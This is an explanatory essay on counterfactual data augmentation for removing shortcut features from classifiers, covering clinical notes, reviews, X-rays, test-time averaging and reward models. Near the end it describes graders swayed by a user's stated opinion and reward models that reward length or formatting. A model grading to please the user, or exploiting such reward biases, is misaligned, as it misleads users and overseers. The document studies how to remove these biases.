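Let Y be the patient's condition, C the caregiver and X the note. X* is the information about the condition that doesn't depend on who wrote the note. The prediction is anticausal:

Y → X* → X ← C,

with a correlation between Y and C that may change from one hospital to the next. The theory assumes that X* can be recovered exactly from the note.

If a hospital assigned patients to caregivers at random, style would reveal nothing about the condition. Feder and colleagues prove that the best classifier for such a hospital uses only X*. It also has the lowest possible worst-case error over all hospitals that differ only in the link between condition and caregiver. The aim is therefore to imitate the randomised hospital using records from an ordinary one. With N patients and K caregivers, training minimises

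(1/NK) · Σᵢ Σ_c loss(h(xᵢ(c)), yᵢ),

where h is the classifier and xᵢ(c) is the note that caregiver c would have written about patient i.

The records contain only one of the K versions for each patient, and the others are hard to infer from the existing notes. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always writes down the readings, while a colleague rarely records them. A program that learns the first caregiver's style from the notes alone may insert false readings into every note it rewrites, because it can't separate the caregiver's habits from the patients' illnesses.

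The remedy is auxiliary data M, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medications. A model needs them in training but not in use. The key assumption is strong ignorability:

X(c) is independent of C given M.

Among patients with the same auxiliary data, who wrote the note must be unrelated to what any particular caregiver would have written. Then

P(X(c)) = ∫ P(X | C = c, M = m) P(m) dm.

We weight caregiver c's real notes so that each type of patient has the same share as in the whole hospital. If 90% of c's patients have high blood pressure but only half of all patients do, c's notes about patients without high blood pressure count for 50% of the total instead of 10%.

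The assumption fails if staff choose caregivers for unrecorded reasons, such as a patient looking unwell in a way that no measurement captures. Each caregiver must also have seen some patients of every type. The paper's formal statement requires only that every type of patient exists, which isn't enough, although the paper later acknowledges that the method needs notes for each combination of caregiver and patient type.

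The formula gives the distribution of c's notes, not the exact note for a given patient. The distribution is enough for training if M includes the label, because each rewritten note is then paired with the right diagnosis.

### Borrowing the change from a similar patient

The main clinical experiments adapt difference-in-differences, a method economists use to compare changes over time. Each patient has a progress note written during the stay and a discharge summary written at the end. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers.

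Suppose caregiver A wrote both texts about patient i. The method looks for a patient j with similar medications and laboratory results whose progress note A also wrote, but whose discharge summary B wrote. It then estimates B's summary of patient i as

xᵢ(B) = xᵢ,progress + (xⱼ,discharge − xⱼ,progress).

If the two numbers in each list measured illness and terseness, patient j might go from (4, 1) to (2, 5), a change of (−2, +4). Adding that change to patient i's progress note at (3, 1) would give an estimated summary at (1, 5).

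This calculation assumes that patient i would have changed in the same way as j. The change in j's texts reflects both B's style and j's recovery, so if j recovered faster than i, the estimated summary makes i look too healthy. Closer matching reduces this error but may not remove it.

The output is a list of numbers, not a readable note. In another version of the method, a large language model receives notes that caregiver c wrote about similar patients and rewrites the original note in that caregiver's style.

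### Rewriting compared with reweighting

A simpler remedy keeps the real notes and gives rare combinations of condition and caregiver more weight:

weight = P(Y) P(C) / P(Y, C).

Suppose half of 1,000 notes are about patients with pneumonia. Caregiver A writes 90% of the pneumonia notes and 10% of the others, and caregiver B writes the rest. Reweighting gives a weight of 5 to each of the 100 notes in the uncommon groups (pneumonia notes by B and other notes by A) and 0.56 to each of the other 900. In the weighted data, knowing who wrote a note no longer helps predict pneumonia. With unlimited data, training on the reweighted notes produces the same ideal classifier as training on perfectly rewritten ones.

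With limited data, the result depends heavily on those 100 notes. The weighted collection gives about as much random error as 360 unweighted notes would. If A wrote 99% of the pneumonia notes and 1% of the others, that number would fall to about 40.

Feder and colleagues compare upper bounds on the error in the randomised hospital. The main sampling term for reweighting is √(2d · log(1/δ)/N), where d grows with the dependence between Y and C and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For rewriting, the bound is

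training error + √(log(1/δ)/N) + D + λ.

D is the average distance between the rewritten notes and the true counterfactual notes, and λ is a remainder. The sampling term doesn't contain d, so a strong correlation does no harm if the rewriting is accurate. This term depends on N, not NK, because nine rewritten versions of a note add information about how notes depend on their authors but don't add nine patients.

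The printed formula for d seems to be upside down. It gives 1.64 and 1.96 for the two examples above and can't exceed 2 with two caregivers, even though reweighting becomes impossible as the rare combinations disappear. Inverting it gives 2.8 and 25, which strengthens the case for rewriting.

The main text defines the remainder λ to be zero when the rewriting is perfect, but the proof uses the sum of two error rates of the best classifier, which is zero only if that classifier makes no mistakes. The conclusion for perfect rewriting still follows directly, since the rewritten notes then match those from the randomised hospital.

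D doesn't shrink as N grows, so reweighting should eventually overtake inaccurate rewriting. A simulation with eight artificial caregivers confirmed this. A correct edit moved the style features from one caregiver's average to another's, while a faulty edit moved them only part of the way. With 600 training examples and a strong correlation, even edits that covered about a fifth of the distance did better than the alternatives, but reweighting overtook them with more data. With about 2,000 examples, edits that covered 30% of the distance reached 84.9% accuracy, while the best possible accuracy was 93.4%.

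These edits changed the nuisance features in the right direction, though not far enough, and did not change the causal features. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about rewriting that invents a blood pressure reading or deletes a symptom.

### Results on records from elsewhere

For the clinical tests, Feder and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-III, a collection of over 2 million notes by about 3,500 healthcare professionals at one Boston hospital. The classifiers used PubMed BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on medical research abstracts.

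Adding the estimated discharge summaries raised precision in recognising medical conditions by more than 7 percentage points, and recall by more than 8, on records from a separate collection. Reweighting and several invariance methods also helped, but less. The pattern was similar when models divided notes into sections. Neither task showed a benefit on notes like those in training.

A third task was to find personal information left in notes after names, dates and other known identifiers were removed. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

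| Training method | MIMIC-III | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 |
| Reweighting and an invariance penalty | 79.8 | 69.6 |
| Language-model examples without matching | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| Causal augmentation | 79.7 | 71.9 |

Causal augmentation was five points better than ordinary training but only two points better than reweighting. The unmatched examples are a useful control because they also added text but did not improve performance elsewhere.

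However, other hospitals have different patients and record formats as well as different caregivers, so better performance there doesn't prove that the model stopped relying on style. A stress test that changes only the author's style, like that of Veitch and colleagues, would check this more directly.

A smaller experiment used restaurant reviews. The label was a high or low rating, and the nuisance factor was whether the reviewer mentioned the food. In the training data, the two were correlated at 0.72. GPT-4 rewrote reviews using examples that had the same rating but differed in whether they mentioned food. When the correlation changed, accuracy was 75% with this augmentation, 68% with reweighting, and 64% without augmentation.

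Rewriting reviews to resemble others with the same ratings, whether or not their habits differed, gave 70%. The paper says this control didn't improve performance, but its table shows a six-point gain. The comparison also favours the full method, which added 2,537 rewritten reviews, while the control added 926.

### A rewritten note that loses a diagnosis

Privacy rules prevent the researchers from publishing real notes, so they show one that GPT-4 wrote and then rewrote in another style. The original describes a 58-year-old man with a history of hypertension, whose X-ray showed infiltrates in both lungs. The rewrite describes a "middle-aged man" with a fever and a cough, and omits the hypertension and the X-ray finding.

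A model learning to detect hypertension would receive this text with a positive label but no evidence for that label. Feder and colleagues describe the rewritten note as more concise and less detailed, and say the quality of such notes was satisfactory. But for this task, the edit damaged a causal feature.

Alternatively, perhaps the terser doctor really would have left out the hypertension. In that case the rewriting is accurate, but the theory's assumption that every note contains all of X* is false. A missing diagnosis is much stronger evidence that the patient doesn't have the condition in a thorough note than in a terse one, so the best prediction depends on who wrote the note. Ignoring the nuisance factor would then discard useful information, as with the wildlife camera and its unreliable flash.

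### An editor that guesses the most likely context

A fluent edit with the right label can still leave a shortcut in place if the editor misjudges how the original text came about. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) studies an editor, human or machine, that decides on the most likely value of the nuisance factor before changing it, and calls this a context-guessing machine.

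Their example is a model that predicts whether a product review is helpful. Helpfulness depends only on how well the review describes the product, and the nuisance factor is whether the reviewer likes the product. Half of the reviewers like it. 10% of all reviewers are sarcastic, and the rest are straightforward.

| Reviewer | Opinion | Tone of the review | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Likes the product | Positive | 45% |
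| Straightforward | Dislikes it | Negative | 45% |
| Sarcastic | Likes the product | Neutral | 5% |
| Sarcastic | Dislikes it | Positive | 5% |

A positive review could come from a straightforward reviewer who likes the product or a sarcastic one who doesn't. If each had held the opposite opinion, the straightforward reviewer would have written a negative review and the sarcastic one a neutral review. Counterfactual invariance means that the prediction doesn't change when the nuisance factor does, so it requires the same prediction for the positive, negative and neutral reviews.

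Because 90% of positive reviews come from people who like the product, the editor that guesses the context treats this reviewer as one of them and produces only the negative version. Mouli and colleagues conclude that the model's prediction for a neutral review can be completely different.

This conclusion also depends on an unstated condition, that the editor never sees a neutral review. Only a sarcastic reviewer who likes the product writes a neutral review, so an editor given one would guess correctly and produce a positive version. The training data would then link neutral to positive and positive to negative, which is enough for full invariance.

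A small change repairs it. Suppose 80% of reviewers are straightforward, 5% are sarcastic and 15% are reserved. Reserved reviewers write a neutral review when they dislike a product and a mildly warm one when they like it. Most neutral reviews now come from reserved people who dislike the product, so the editor turns neutral reviews into mildly warm ones. The edits link positive reviews only with negative ones, and neutral reviews only with mildly warm ones, even though the editor has seen every kind of review.

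Mouli and colleagues prove, without relying on the table, that the invariance this kind of editor imposes is never stronger than counterfactual invariance and can be strictly weaker. They prove the second part with a separate linear example. As a remedy, they suggest sampling the context in proportion to its probability, or giving human editors several likely contexts to work from.

The clinical method avoids this mistake because hospital records name each note's author. An editor of product reviews could avoid it too if reviewers had stated their opinions separately from their reviews.

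### Several confounded factors at once

Recording one nuisance factor is not enough when several are correlated with the label. In *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) study images in which hidden common causes link the causal feature Z₀, such as a digit's shape, to spurious features Z₁ to Z_n, such as its colour and background.

They measure confounding by mutual information, the amount that one feature reveals about another. It is zero only if the two are independent. In their graph, no feature causes another, so there are three ways to make Z₀ independent of the spurious features:

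- Set Z₀ at random and leave the rest alone.
- Set every confounded spurious feature at random.
- Do both.

Reddy and colleagues recommend changing the causal feature, here the digit, and labelling the new image accordingly. Randomising the digit breaks its link to every spurious feature at once, including those nobody has listed, whereas randomising the spurious features works only if all of them are edited. Colour and background may still be correlated with each other, but neither predicts the digit in the new images.

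They prove this only for the new images. The method adds these to the original training set, which weakens the shortcut without removing it, as with the redrawn cow pictures. If each digit has its own colour in 95% of the originals, then 52.5% of an equal mixture of original and new images still have the expected colour.

In the experiments, the image generators were trained on the part of the training data that didn't follow the spurious pattern, so someone must be able to identify those images. The table shows accuracy on test images without the spurious correlations. In 95% of the training images, the digits had a typical colour and background, or a typical texture and background. The last column shows accuracy at recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs.

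| Training method | Coloured digits | Textured digits | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 50.1% | 41.8% | 91.2% |
| Extra copies of images that break the pattern | 57.4% | 45.5% | 92.6% |
| Causal feature changed, diffusion model | 73.8% | 62.7% | 94.7% |
| Causal feature changed, variational autoencoder | 51.6% | 31.9% | 91.3% |
| Causal feature changed, adversarial network | 41.0% | 17.5% | 90.8% |
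| Spurious features changed, CycleGAN | 46.3% | 34.7% | 90.5% |
| All features changed, counterfactual generative network | 47.5% | 43.8% | 72.9% |

The diffusion model gave the best results by a wide margin. The other two generators simulated the same intervention, but on textured digits both did worse than no augmentation, so a good causal argument doesn't compensate for poor images. The table can't show which intervention is best, because each one used different generators.

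### Edits to the wrong passage

Changing the causal feature of a text requires finding the words that express it. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (Plyler, Green and Chi, 2022) automates this step. A selector network picks out a rationale, the passage that should justify the label. A language model then replaces that passage to fit the opposite label and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

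Suppose a beer review labeled "good smell" reads "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific." The right edit changes the first sentence to "This beer smells awful" and flips the label. The sentence about taste then appears with both labels and no longer predicts either. But beers that smell good usually taste good too, so the selector may pick the second sentence by mistake. The edited review then describes a beer that smells great and tastes awful, but is wrongly labeled "bad smell". Together, the original and edited reviews teach the model to ignore smell.

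Let α be the share of reviews in which the selector picks the wrong sentence. Plyler and colleagues assume that these errors are random and that the replacement text always fits the new label. With Y as the smell label, X₁ as the text about smell and X₂ as the text about taste, the combined data have

P′(Y | X₁) = α P(Y) + (1 − α) P(Y | X₁)

P′(Y | X₂) = (1 − α) P(Y) + α P(Y | X₂).

Suppose each passage on its own predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. If the selector is wrong in 20% of reviews, the smell text predicts the label correctly 70% of the time in the combined data, and the taste text 55%. If the selector is wrong in half of reviews, both figures are 62.5%, so the edits do not make the smell text more predictive than the taste text.

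The paper counts augmentation as beneficial if the spurious text loses more mutual information with the label than the causal text does. The stronger the shortcut, the more errors the selector can make while still meeting this criterion. A stricter criterion requires the causal text to end up as the better predictor, because the next selector searches for the most informative passage. The table gives both limits on selector errors when the smell text predicts the label correctly 75% of the time.

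| Accuracy of the taste text alone | Maximum error rate, paper's criterion | Maximum error rate for smell to be the better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 71% |
| 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 83% | 38% |

A stronger shortcut makes the paper's test easier to pass, because there is more to gain from editing, but defeating the shortcut then takes a more accurate selector. In the last row, a selector that is wrong in 80% of reviews still passes the test. The smell text then predicts correctly only 55% of the time and the taste text 82%, so a new selector would choose taste again. A strong shortcut is also likely to have misled the first selector, which learned from the same unedited reviews.

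Plyler and colleagues report that augmentation improved the passages selected from hotel and beer reviews. Their analysis of beer reviews also shows why the paper's error limit varies between datasets. When ratings of appearance and other qualities were strongly correlated, the phrase "light bodied" carried more information about a beer's appearance, relative to "no lacing".

### Whether other variables should change too

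Even with an accurate editor, we still have to decide how an edit should change everything that depends on the edited factor. Pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, compresses them. It can also leave patients too ill to stand for an X-ray, so staff image them lying down, which gives a different view of the chest. A strict counterfactual without the fluid might therefore show larger lungs and a standing view.

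In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) compared effusion edits that kept the view fixed with edits that changed it when their causal graph implied they should. Both kinds of edit changed the effusion successfully in 82.7% of cases, but letting the view change made the images less realistic and the edits harder to reverse.

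If the images are meant to train a classifier to detect effusion, changing the view would also defeat the purpose, because the new images would again pair effusion with patients lying down. Lung volume should change, though, because compressed lungs are a stable sign of effusion, and an image with added fluid and unaffected lungs would teach the classifier something false. Whether the edit should include a consequence of effusion depends on whether that consequence's relation to the label holds across hospitals. Both relations are causal, but hospitals can change how they position patients.

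Editing the view directly is simpler, because in this graph the view affects only the image. Xing and colleagues started with training data in which view and effusion were correlated, and added copies of the images with the opposite view. Under the strongest correlation, changing the view altered 59% of the classifier's predictions without augmentation (47% according to another passage) and 11.5% with it. However, the edits were imperfect. After the view was changed, a separate classifier identified the original effusion status in only 73% of images, though some of the mismatches may be that classifier's own errors.

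In their graph, sex also has no effect on the other recorded variables, so editing it changes only how the patient looks in the X-ray. An augmentation that keeps the label has to hold the disease fixed even if sex affects the risk of that disease, just as gender swapping holds a person's occupation fixed.

*To do(x) or not to do(x)* compares the options more systematically, using a graph in which age affects both effusion and lung volume, and effusion affects lung volume. The researchers made effusion correlate with sex in the training data, then added images to balance the two. Averaged over different amounts of bias and labelling, the area under the ROC curve (50 is guessing, 100 is perfect) was 78.9 without augmentation, 79.8 with edits that changed only the chosen variable, and 81.7 with edits that also changed its effects. When every image was labelled, the approaches performed about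 equally well.

A third approach let every associated variable change, regardless of the direction of causation. It averaged 81.5, but adding or removing an effusion shifted the patient's apparent age by 9.7 years, compared with 3.8 years when changes followed the causal arrows. Age should have stayed the same because it is a cause of effusion in this graph.

The causal method helps only if the causal arrows are right. In a test with synthetic digits, reversing them made the method do as badly as the worse of the two alternatives in every case.

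## What must be known before the edit can be chosen

Getting the direction of the causal arrows wrong can ruin an augmentation. The training data generally don't show which way the arrows point, because two causal models that call for opposite edits can produce exactly the same pictures and labels.

### Two explanations of the same data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) constructs such a pair of models. In an example that applies its figures to 800 coloured digits, each picture has a shape, a colour and a label, each with two possible values. The shape agrees with the label in 75% of the pictures, and the colour agrees with it in 85%. Half of the pictures come from setting A and half from setting B, but nobody recorded which.

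In one model, the shape causes the label and agrees with it 75% of the time in both settings, A and B. The label influences the colour, which agrees with it 80% of the time in A and 90% in B. In the other model, the colour causes the label and agrees with it 85% of the time in both settings. The label influences the shape, which agrees with it 80% of the time in A and 70% in B.

| Agrees with the label | All pictures | Shape causal, A | Shape causal, B | Colour causal, A | Colour causal, B |
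|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 510 | 240 | 270 | 272 | 238 |
| Shape only | 90 | 60 | 30 | 48 | 42 |
| Colour only | 170 | 80 | 90 | 68 | 102 |
| Neither | 30 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 18 |

Without a record of the settings, we see only the totals for all pictures, which are the same under both models. If shape is causal, we should recolour every picture at random and keep its label. A classifier trained on the result will be right 75% of the time in any setting. If colour is causal, we should redraw the digits at random and keep the colours, and the classifier will be right 85% of the time.

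The wrong edit removes the causal feature and leaves the classifier with only the spurious one. If that feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time in a new setting, accuracy falls to 10%. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. Accuracy on held-out pictures wouldn't either, because it is higher for a classifier that uses colour in both cases.

Lin and colleagues prove that, for any distribution in which the spurious features are associated with the label, some other causal model produces the same distribution and makes at least one of those features causal. For this theorem, they count only the direct causes of the label as invariant features.

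Methods that seem to need only inputs and labels therefore rely on a hidden assumption. One of them, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), trains an ordinary model, uses it to divide the data into artificial settings, and then looks for features that predict the label equally well in each. EIIL works if the ordinary model relied on the shortcut. Lin and colleagues tested it on Colored MNIST and on a variant in which colour determines the label and shape is spurious. The table gives accuracy on test images where the spurious feature agrees with the label 10% of the time.

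| Method | Told the settings? | Shape causal | Colour causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Colour is the stronger signal in both datasets. Ordinary training uses it and EIIL discards it, so each method succeeds on one dataset and fails on the other. Only the method that was given the settings does well on both.

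### What a record of time or place can add

The selection algorithm of Ilse and colleagues also needed to know which domain each image came from. Lin and colleagues ask for less. Their method, ZIN, uses side information Z, such as the date or location of each example, and learns how to divide the examples into settings from that. Training minimises

loss(ω, Φ) + λ · Σ_k [loss_k(ω, Φ) − loss_k(ω_k, Φ)],

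where Φ selects the features, ω is a classifier shared by all settings, and ω_k is the best classifier for setting k alone. The bracket is positive if a setting would benefit from its own classifier, which is a sign that the selected features relate to the label differently there. Meanwhile, the method looks for the division of the examples, based on Z, that makes this penalty as large as possible.

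Suppose shape is causal in the example and Z reveals the setting. A classifier that uses only shape has no penalty, because shape is equally reliable in A and B. Also using colour adds a penalty of about 0.009 (with cross-entropy loss and natural logarithms) but lowers the ordinary loss by 0.208. The shape-only classifier therefore has the lower total loss only if λ exceeds about 24, so a shortcut that varies little between settings is hard to remove even when the side information is right.

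Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the invariant features under some technical assumptions and two conditions on Z:

- Once we know the invariant features, Z tells us nothing more about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division of the data based on Z changes how that feature relates to the label.

They also prove that both conditions are necessary. If Z violates the condition on invariant features, the method discards some features it should keep. If no division exposes a particular spurious feature, the method keeps it.

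Checking the first condition takes causal knowledge, because Z can be neither a direct cause nor a direct effect of the label. For example, if countries differ in how many cows they have and some of the animals are hard to make out, the country where a photographer worked would be unsuitable because knowing it would help to identify those animals.

One experiment trained models to detect smiling in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious feature. The side information consisted of annotations such as "young", "eyeglasses" and "blond hair", but not gender. Accuracy in the worst test setting was 47.6% with either ordinary training or one annotation, 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation, which used gender labels, reached 75.0%. The annotations probably helped because some of them are correlated with gender. "High cheekbones" was a doubtful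 choice, since smiling raises the cheeks.

In another experiment, models trained on other continents predicted land cover in Africa from satellite data. Accuracy was 58.3% with ordinary training, 66.1% when ZIN used latitude and longitude, and 62.5% when it used climate records. Lin and colleagues explain that climate is itself informative about land cover, which violates their condition. EIIL reached 64.8% with no side information, so its hidden assumption seems to have suited this dataset.

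### Averaging over edits of a known shortcut

Someone who already knows the shortcut may not need to retrain the model. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit the test examples instead. Suppose a language model has to decide whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and it learned to use gender as a shortcut. A second model writes one version of the biography about a man and one about a woman. The first model classifies both, and the method averages its answers:

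f(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) · M(τ(x, s)).

Here τ(x, s) is biography x rewritten with gender s, M is the predicted probability of "paralegal", and the weights w_s add up to 1. If the editor changes only gender and the weights don't depend on the person's original gender, the prediction doesn't either.

The best weights depend on the training data. If 95% of the paralegals in training were women, 95% of the attorneys were men, and a person's duties alone imply an 80% chance of being a paralegal, then an accurate model of the training data puts that chance at 98.7% for the female version and 17.4% for the male version. Weighting the two equally gives an average of 58%, which is too low because the duties imply 80%.

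The optimal weight on each version is the share of that gender among training biographies with the same duties. For women this is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, and the weighted average is

0.77 × 98.7% + 0.23 × 17.4% = 80%.

Matton and colleagues prove that such weights always recover the probability based on the label-relevant content alone. The proof applies the law of total probability to people with the same duties. It assumes that the task is anticausal and that only the link between shortcut and label changes from training to use.

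A user without the training data can't calculate these shares, but can instead weight each version by the probability the language model assigns to its text. This gives the optimal weights if the model has accurately learned the distribution of the training texts and the editor's versions differ in probability only because of the shortcut. An awkward rewrite would get too little weight because its wording would also lower its probability.

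Fixed weights need neither assumption. Let f*(x) be the ideal prediction. In the assumed causal graph,

log-odds of M(τ(x, s)) = log-odds of f*(x) + λ(s),

λ(s) = log [P(s | paralegal) / P(s | attorney)].

Changing the gender shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every biography, so an average with fixed weights ranks people in the same order as the ideal predictor. Its probabilities may still be wrong, as with the 58% above.

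Matton and colleagues combine the two approaches in a procedure called Select-CTTA. It uses the model's own weights only if unlabelled test data pass three checks:

1. Changing the shortcut shifts the predictions substantially.
2. The weights don't pile up on one version.
3. The weights vary with the content in the way that the predictions imply.

Otherwise it uses equal weights.

They tested six open language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on the biographies and on grading solutions to math problems. In the grading task, the shortcut was a sentence at the end giving the user's opinion of the solution. They fine-tuned the models on data with a strong shortcut, then tested them on data where its link with the label was reversed. Some models learned to predict the whole text and others only the answer. The table gives the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class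 above a random example of the other, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Maths, whole text | Biographies, whole text | Maths, answer only | Biographies, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Model's own weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Retrained without the shortcut | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

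Averaging removed most of the damage and often matched retraining on balanced data. Averaging with the model's own weights did worse than averaging with equal weights when the model was trained only to predict the answers. The theory predicts this, because such training does not teach the model to match the distribution of the texts.

The method also helped models that had no fine-tuning. Their grading score rose from 0.113 to 0.609 when the user's opinion was usually wrong, but only from 0.549 to 0.609 when the opinion was unrelated to whether the solution was correct. Removing a shortcut does harm if the shortcut still holds. In that case, the grading score of the models fine-tuned on whole texts fell from 0.961 to 0.725.

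Models that ranked solutions well didn't always grade them well. With equal weights on the three versions and the usual 50% threshold, the fine-tuned models graded only 52% of solutions correctly. This was because "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct" and "I think this solution is correct" each appeared 19 times as often with correct solutions as with incorrect ones in the training data. Two of the three versions therefore pushed the prediction towards "correct", and a solution with an even chance of being right would get an average prediction of 65%. Putting all the weight on the apparently neutral "unsure" version was no better, with 51% of solutions graded correctly.

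The biography test also favoured the method, because it included only paralegal biographies that the editor had managed to rewrite in male, female and gender-neutral versions.

All of this requires a person to name the shortcut and list its values, as Matton and colleagues acknowledge. If the model also favours long solutions, the average keeps that bias because every version has the same length. The average also discards useful evidence if someone mistakes a causal feature for a shortcut.

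### A teacher who judges the edits

People may recognise a shortcut when they see it even if they couldn't have named it beforehand. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) uses this ability to repair image classifiers. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people.) The method repeats three steps:

1. A generator edits an image until the classifier changes its prediction.
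2. A teacher, either a person or another model, decides whether the edit changed the causal feature.
3. The edited image joins the training data, with the new label if the causal feature changed and the original label if it didn't.

In the paper's example, a classifier distinguishes growing ovarian follicles from primordial ones. Removing the granulosa cells from a growing follicle makes it look primordial, so the teacher accepts the new label. In another image, the generator changes the label from "primordial" to "growing" by enlarging the follicle without adding any granulosa cells. The teacher rejects this change, and the classifier learns from the image that size alone doesn't determine the class. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) follows the same procedure.

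The teacher needs to know what determines the label, as the people who edited film reviews did, but doesn't have to list the spurious features. The 2023 paper argues that the method is as robust to the teacher's mistakes as ordinary supervised learning is to wrong labels, which is reasonable if the mistakes are random. But a teacher who shares the model's mistake and believes that large follicles are growing will approve the enlarged image and its new label, which strengthens the shortcut.

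*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) makes the edits much faster and uses only those that failed to change the causal feature. On balanced test data, the repair removed 77% of the remaining error for synthetic squares, 36% when hair colour was correlated with gender, and 35% for tissue images whose tumour labels were correlated with the hospital.

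The teacher in these tests was a classifier trained on data without the shortcut. Anyone who had such a classifier could use it instead of the method, so the results show what the method can do with an excellent teacher, but not that it works without one.

The teacher can also judge edits in groups. The edits in a group share a direction, meaning one kind of change in the internal representation of a large vision model, and the teacher judges them together from a page of before-and-after pictures. With 10 directions, 5 classifiers and 100 edits each, this takes 10 decisions instead of 5,000. On the squares, group judgments removed 80% of the error and individual judgments 79%, but on hair colour group judgments removed only 21%, compared with 33% for individual ones. Bender and colleagues explain that the hair-colour directions were less cleanly separated, so one wrong or ambiguous judgment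 affected many images.

They also used the method to look for unknown shortcuts in a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. The method ranks directions by how often an edit along them changes the classifier's decision, and one of the authors judged the results. They found that the classifier used rail tracks as a shortcut. Training on the edited images raised average accuracy across the combinations of car type, with or without tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%. The evidence is weak because the original classifier made only two errors on 45 test images with tracks.

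The automatic names for the directions were unreliable. "Bin" changed the body of the car, which is a causal feature, while "tracks" produced a view down the rails, often with no car in it. If a picture without a car keeps the label "passenger car", the label is wrong. A filter for unrealistic images may remove some of these pictures, but an empty track can be realistic.

A teacher can also judge only the edits that the generator produces. If no direction corresponds to a shortcut, the teacher will not see that shortcut. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the generator and the directions.

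### Words that most classifiers use

*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify spurious words automatically. It trains several classifiers on the same data and measures which words matter most to each one's predictions. It treats words that matter to most of the classifiers as causal and those that matter only to a minority as spurious. A large language model then breaks the text into short statements, changes those with causal words to fit another label, keeps those with spurious words, and writes a new text from the result.

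The assumption that classifiers agree on causal features and differ in their shortcuts fails when a shortcut is easy to learn. In the example with 800 digits, every classifier would rely heavily on colour, even when shape is causal. The theorem of Lin and colleagues still applies when more classifiers are trained on the same distribution.

Voting can then strengthen the shortcut. If most classifiers associate "horror" with bad reviews, the language model may remove the word from the positive version, and the new data would again link it with negative reviews. If only one classifier detects a subtle but genuine criticism, the method keeps that criticism in a review now labelled positive.

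The results don't clearly separate the benefit of voting from that of varied new text. Jin and colleagues also had a language model choose the causal and spurious words. Across four classifiers and four datasets, voting gave higher accuracy in 10 cases, lower in 4 and the same in 2, and most of the differences were small.

Their method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.3% to 87.2% on film reviews that people had edited to flip the label. An earlier system for automatic edits reached 86.1%. The 52.3% baseline is surprisingly low, since Kaushik and colleagues' BERT had scored 88% without any edited training data.

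Jin and colleagues also report better results on Yelp reviews after training on film reviews, but it isn't clear what the scores measure. They take one of the comparison figures from a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar text, which is a different task from classifying sentiment.

For gender bias, the method takes the spurious words from the word list of Zhao and colleagues rather than discovering them, so both the knowledge and its gaps again come from people.

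### Listing what should matter

Crome (2025) is a method for training reward models, which score a chatbot's answers as a substitute for human judgment. Reward models often give higher scores to long or neatly formatted answers because people's choices in the training data correlate with length and formatting. Nobody can list every such feature, so Crome starts from the causal attributes instead.

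In Crome, a language model first lists the qualities that should make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also trains the reward model on pairs of answers that are marked as equally good and differ mainly in other qualities. One way to create such a pair is to attach two existing answers to an unrelated question. Since neither answer is relevant to the new question, the reward model learns not to prefer one for its length or style.

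This requires knowing the causal features instead of the spurious ones. If the list omits clarity, no rewrite trains the reward model to prefer clear answers, and labeling a clear answer and a muddled one as a tie trains it to ignore clarity. Joshi and He found the same problem with edits that cover only some of the causal features. If the list includes "thoroughness" and the language model makes answers more thorough by making them longer, the edits reinforce the reward model's preference for length.
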